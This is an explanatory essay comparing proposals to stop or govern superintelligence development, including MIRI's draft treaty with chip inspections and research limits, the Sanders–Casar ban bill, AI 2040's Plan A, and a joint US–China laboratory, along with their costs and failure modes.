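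Chips are the easiest part of this to inspect. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

If somebody hid 1,000 H100s instead, the chips could break the upper limit in 12 days at the same speed, but they would need about 16 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, then after three years the hidden chips could achieve that result in seven months.

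For this reason, the agreement also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and new ways to make them. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

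Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. This research could be hard to separate from illegal research, because a method that helps a medical model learn from fewer examples might also help a general-purpose one. The technical body would have to settle such cases one by one. A researcher might not know that a discovery was illegal until after making it, and the draft provides secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries.

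### Could the members cheat?

Inspectors would monitor declared data centres with cameras and power readings, and would rerun some of the work that operators reported. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, slow connections would make large training runs impractical but still let a data centre answer users' questions. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

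Finding undeclared chips is harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To check on research, officials would interview scientists, track where they work, and place auditors in former AI companies. This is more feasible than it sounds, because the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. But a few people working on an alternative to deep learning with ordinary computers might escape notice.

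The draft also requires a country to open suspicious sites to inspectors within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its satellites, spies and informants, and might reasonably treat the veto as evidence of cheating, which could expose a violation but could also end the agreement.

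A more serious problem has developed since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. In 2025 existing models did not seem able to do much AI research, so inspectors could focus on preventing new training. The team warned that once models could do such research, inspectors would also have to monitor what the models were working on, which would be harder and more intrusive. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, the agreement already needs some of the controls that the team hoped to avoid by acting early.

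### Countries that refuse to join

Even if every member obeyed, a country outside the agreement could keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

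In a reply to this objection, MIRI concedes that a pause can't fully remove the risk unless it covers the whole world. Partial membership could make things worse, because cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones continued. AI researchers might move to countries with no limits, and members might secretly send forbidden work there. Companies in countries considering membership would also lobby against joining, for fear of losing business to less scrupulous rivals.

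MIRI answers that outsiders would lack the chips, because members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory those chips use. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, though MIRI admits that better algorithms could eventually cancel the members' advantage.

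This should work better than current American controls, which try to exclude the country best able to build its own chip industry. With China inside the agreement, the countries outside it would be much weaker. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest something similar for AI.

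Members of the agreement would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and anyone who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. Former AI researchers could get paid positions in safer fields, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

Countries that joined would get supervised access to AI chips, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions, including import bans on their AI services. If a country still tried to build a superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", starting with sanctions and going as far as cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, air strikes. The draft allows these actions only to stop the project, and forbids using them as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

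The precedents for such action are mixed. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. MIRI also cites the sanctions on North Korea, which made its nuclear programme expensive but did not prevent it. A similar result with superintelligence would be a disaster. Members would promise not to retaliate against a properly limited strike, but the country under attack would not have promised this. If that country had nuclear weapons, the strike would carry much the same danger as the threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

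MIRI's plan therefore includes a restriction by country, with export controls much like those the United States already uses, but the members first accept limits on their own training. An outside country could get chips by accepting the same training limits as the United States and China, although it would not get an equal vote.

### What a halt would cost

A system for tracking chips and researchers could be very useful to an authoritarian government. The agreement would also give two governments a veto over larger training runs in every member country. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if somebody aligns one, but otherwise those people won't control it either, and the case for accepting the surveillance rests on the danger of extinction. Scher and colleagues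 suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards, but governments don't always give up emergency powers when the emergency ends.

A halt would also delay the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps including treatments that would save many lives. The loss might be smaller than it first appears, since people would keep finding uses for existing models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, claims that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would, over the following 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. Anyone who thinks the danger is remote will still see little reason to give up the benefits that only more capable AI would bring.

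Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. Even Amodei, who wants developers to slow down, opposes a complete stop. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft proposes moving in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. Second, they would open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits that each could verify. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage.

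A gradual approach is risky because a halt gets harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The draft may be right about the urgency, but a government that won't yet sign the full treaty might still agree to count its chips. Middle powers could also push the two leading countries towards an agreement. Eva B presents the middle-power trade coalition as a complement to verification rules like MIRI's, intended for a world where few countries join at first.

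### Bans in national law

Some politicians want their own countries to forbid superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator wrote safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

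Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the bill that day as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, but MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it. To become law, the bill would need the signature of a president who has rejected much milder calls to slow down, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

The definition is also very broad. In Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it includes any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That would cover AGI, and people who think AGI is already here could argue that it covers models now on sale. This breadth makes it harder for a developer to build something dangerous while staying just under the legal limit, but it would also bring far more opposition from companies and their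 customers.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed his own bill. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without the government's support. A British ban would have more effect than one in most middle powers, because Google DeepMind is based in London. But Google could continue the work in California.

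A national ban binds developers at home and leaves foreign ones free, which is almost the reverse of the restrictions the United States has tried so far. If China were nine months behind and did not stop, an American ban might delay the first superintelligence by only nine months or so. An earlier Sanders bill, a moratorium on new data centres, addressed part of this problem. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, it would have banned exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China. Because a country could have ended the ban on its imports by changing its laws, the bill would have used chip controls to encourage protections abroad as well as to keep a rival behind.

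### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk estimate Gan used, thinks a permanent halt is too fragile. In July 2026 it published its alternative, Plan A, in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group stresses that this is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* begins much like a halt. Each country declares its computing power, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models while the governments negotiate. Development may later continue under joint regulation if a developer can make a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that its next system will be safe. In the scenario, AI reaches the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and the governments hold it there for several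 years. The economy grows so fast that they have to limit its growth to one doubling a year.

The group calls a complete and permanent pause Plan S, and gives two main reasons against it. The first is that treaties don't last. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 gives the example of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after thirty years. If a halt had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. After a collapse, a race might resume when relations between the superpowers were worse. The group would therefore rather build a superintelligence while the agreement still holds.

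The second reason is that a longer halt gives secret projects more time to succeed. Under Plan A, a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal ones, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview. Under Plan S, the legal projects would stop advancing, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them. This is an advantage of Plan A only if the legal systems are safe enough to rely on for defence.

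*AI 2040* accepts that Plan S could be better if the treaty were stable and building more capable AI early on did little for safety. Its disagreement with MIRI is therefore partly about whether researchers can learn to align a superintelligence by studying human-level AI. In a comment, one author says that Plan A mostly relies on having a huge amount of time with human-level AI. He worries that making these systems competent at philosophical questions may be very difficult, and wishes the group had written about it more carefully.

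Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan could make a collapse of the agreement far more dangerous. Software progress is on hold from about 2030, but the world keeps building data centres, so total computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement broke down in 2040, a calculation that would have taken all the world's AI chips ten years in 2030 would take about nine hours. AI systems improving one another at that speed would leave people very little time to react.

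*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that the danger also depends on what people know about alignment when the explosion starts, so speed may not be the main cause. A decade of study might be worth the extra speed. This is plausible, but it depends on the research producing methods that work. If it doesn't, the world will have 10,000 times the computing power and no better idea of how to use it safely. A limit on new chips would reduce this danger, but it would also give up some of the growth that makes the plan attractive.

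The deal also leaves some political questions open. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal explains how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together. If American regulators accepted a safety case and Chinese ones rejected it, somebody would need the authority to decide. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president could not simply impose such a plan, because Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Both objections have some force, although MIRI's draft addresses the first by requiring consensus before anything goes ahead.

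Others object to any tracking of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues in response that governments could leave ordinary computers alone, because a secret project would have to gather an enormous number of them without anyone noticing. It concedes that this might change if production of consumer hardware doubled. Options under Plan A would then include a quota on consumer chips or a redesign that made them useless for training AI.

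The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario implausible and doesn't think superintelligence would mean near-omnipotence. If he is right, neither Plan A nor a halt is worthwhile, but the safety case for restricting AI by country is also much weaker.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent risk unacceptable, so Plan A would be too dangerous by their standard.

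### A convention or a joint laboratory

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention in 2026, which could give middle powers more influence than MIRI's two-member council would. But bringing more countries into the negotiations would make a superintelligence safer only if those countries agreed to bind the builders and could check that the builders complied.

The United States and China could also build a superintelligence together in a jointly owned laboratory. Neither would then have to fear that the other was about to build one first. If racing causes most of the danger, as it does in Gan's model, a joint laboratory could remove most of it.

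However, like nationality, shared ownership does not directly affect training. In the earlier example where alignment had a 50 per cent chance of being too hard for anyone, replacing two careless national projects with one careful joint project would reduce the risk, but only to 56 per cent.

The laboratory also would not be careful merely because it had no rival. Its directors could still have a deadline, or a president who wanted results before an election. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project set risk thresholds in advance, require a safety case before each new stage, and let both technical staff and leaders order an emergency pause. It also recommends protected channels for dissent and an expert board with binding authority. These rules are sensible, but a national laboratory could adopt them too.

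Joint ownership might make the rules easier to enforce, because each country's staff would see what the other's were doing. But it would also create new problems, because one partner could copy the weights and leave to continue alone, or the two could use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else. They would still have to stop other countries and companies from building their own, so they would need chip controls as well as the joint laboratory.

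Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because they think nobody, including international regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. But they list a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending a halt, so a joint laboratory could come after their agreement, once there was good evidence that it would succeed.

### Which plans answer the argument

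The argument against restriction relies on at least one builder continuing to work. The plans deal with that builder in different ways, so they depend on different assumptions about alignment.

| Plan | Who may build superintelligence | What binds the builders | How outsiders are stopped | What it assumes about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls alone | Developers in permitted countries | Only domestic law | Denial of chips | Developers can solve it within the lead |
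| Sanders–Casar bill | Nobody in the United States | A permanent ban and a temporary pause | Future international agreements | Nothing, if other countries also stop |
| MIRI's agreement | Nobody until it is safe | Limits on training and research, with inspections | Denial of chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Nothing while the halt holds |
| Plan A | Developers under joint American and Chinese regulation | Safety cases and slower progress | A worldwide deal with chip tracking | About ten extra years, with help from human-level AI, will be enough |
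| Joint laboratory | One shared project | Its own rules and board | Its owners must exclude everyone else | A careful builder without rivals can solve it |

MIRI's agreement answers the argument most directly, because it also stops the builders that a restriction would permit. It works even if alignment is impossible, as long as the treaty survives and nobody cheats successfully. To end the halt safely, researchers would have to solve alignment without building the systems they wanted to align and without research that the treaty bans. A national ban gives the same protection only if the other countries able to build a superintelligence adopt one too.

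Plan A and a joint laboratory both let a builder continue and try to make it careful. They answer the argument only if careful builders usually succeed. In the example, 50 of the 56 percentage points of risk came from the possibility that alignment was too hard for anyone, and only a halt reduces that part of the risk. If the chance of that were 2 per cent instead of 50, with the middle case as likely as before, a careful laboratory's risk would be 8 per cent. A halt could then be the more dangerous choice if it might collapse into a careless race.
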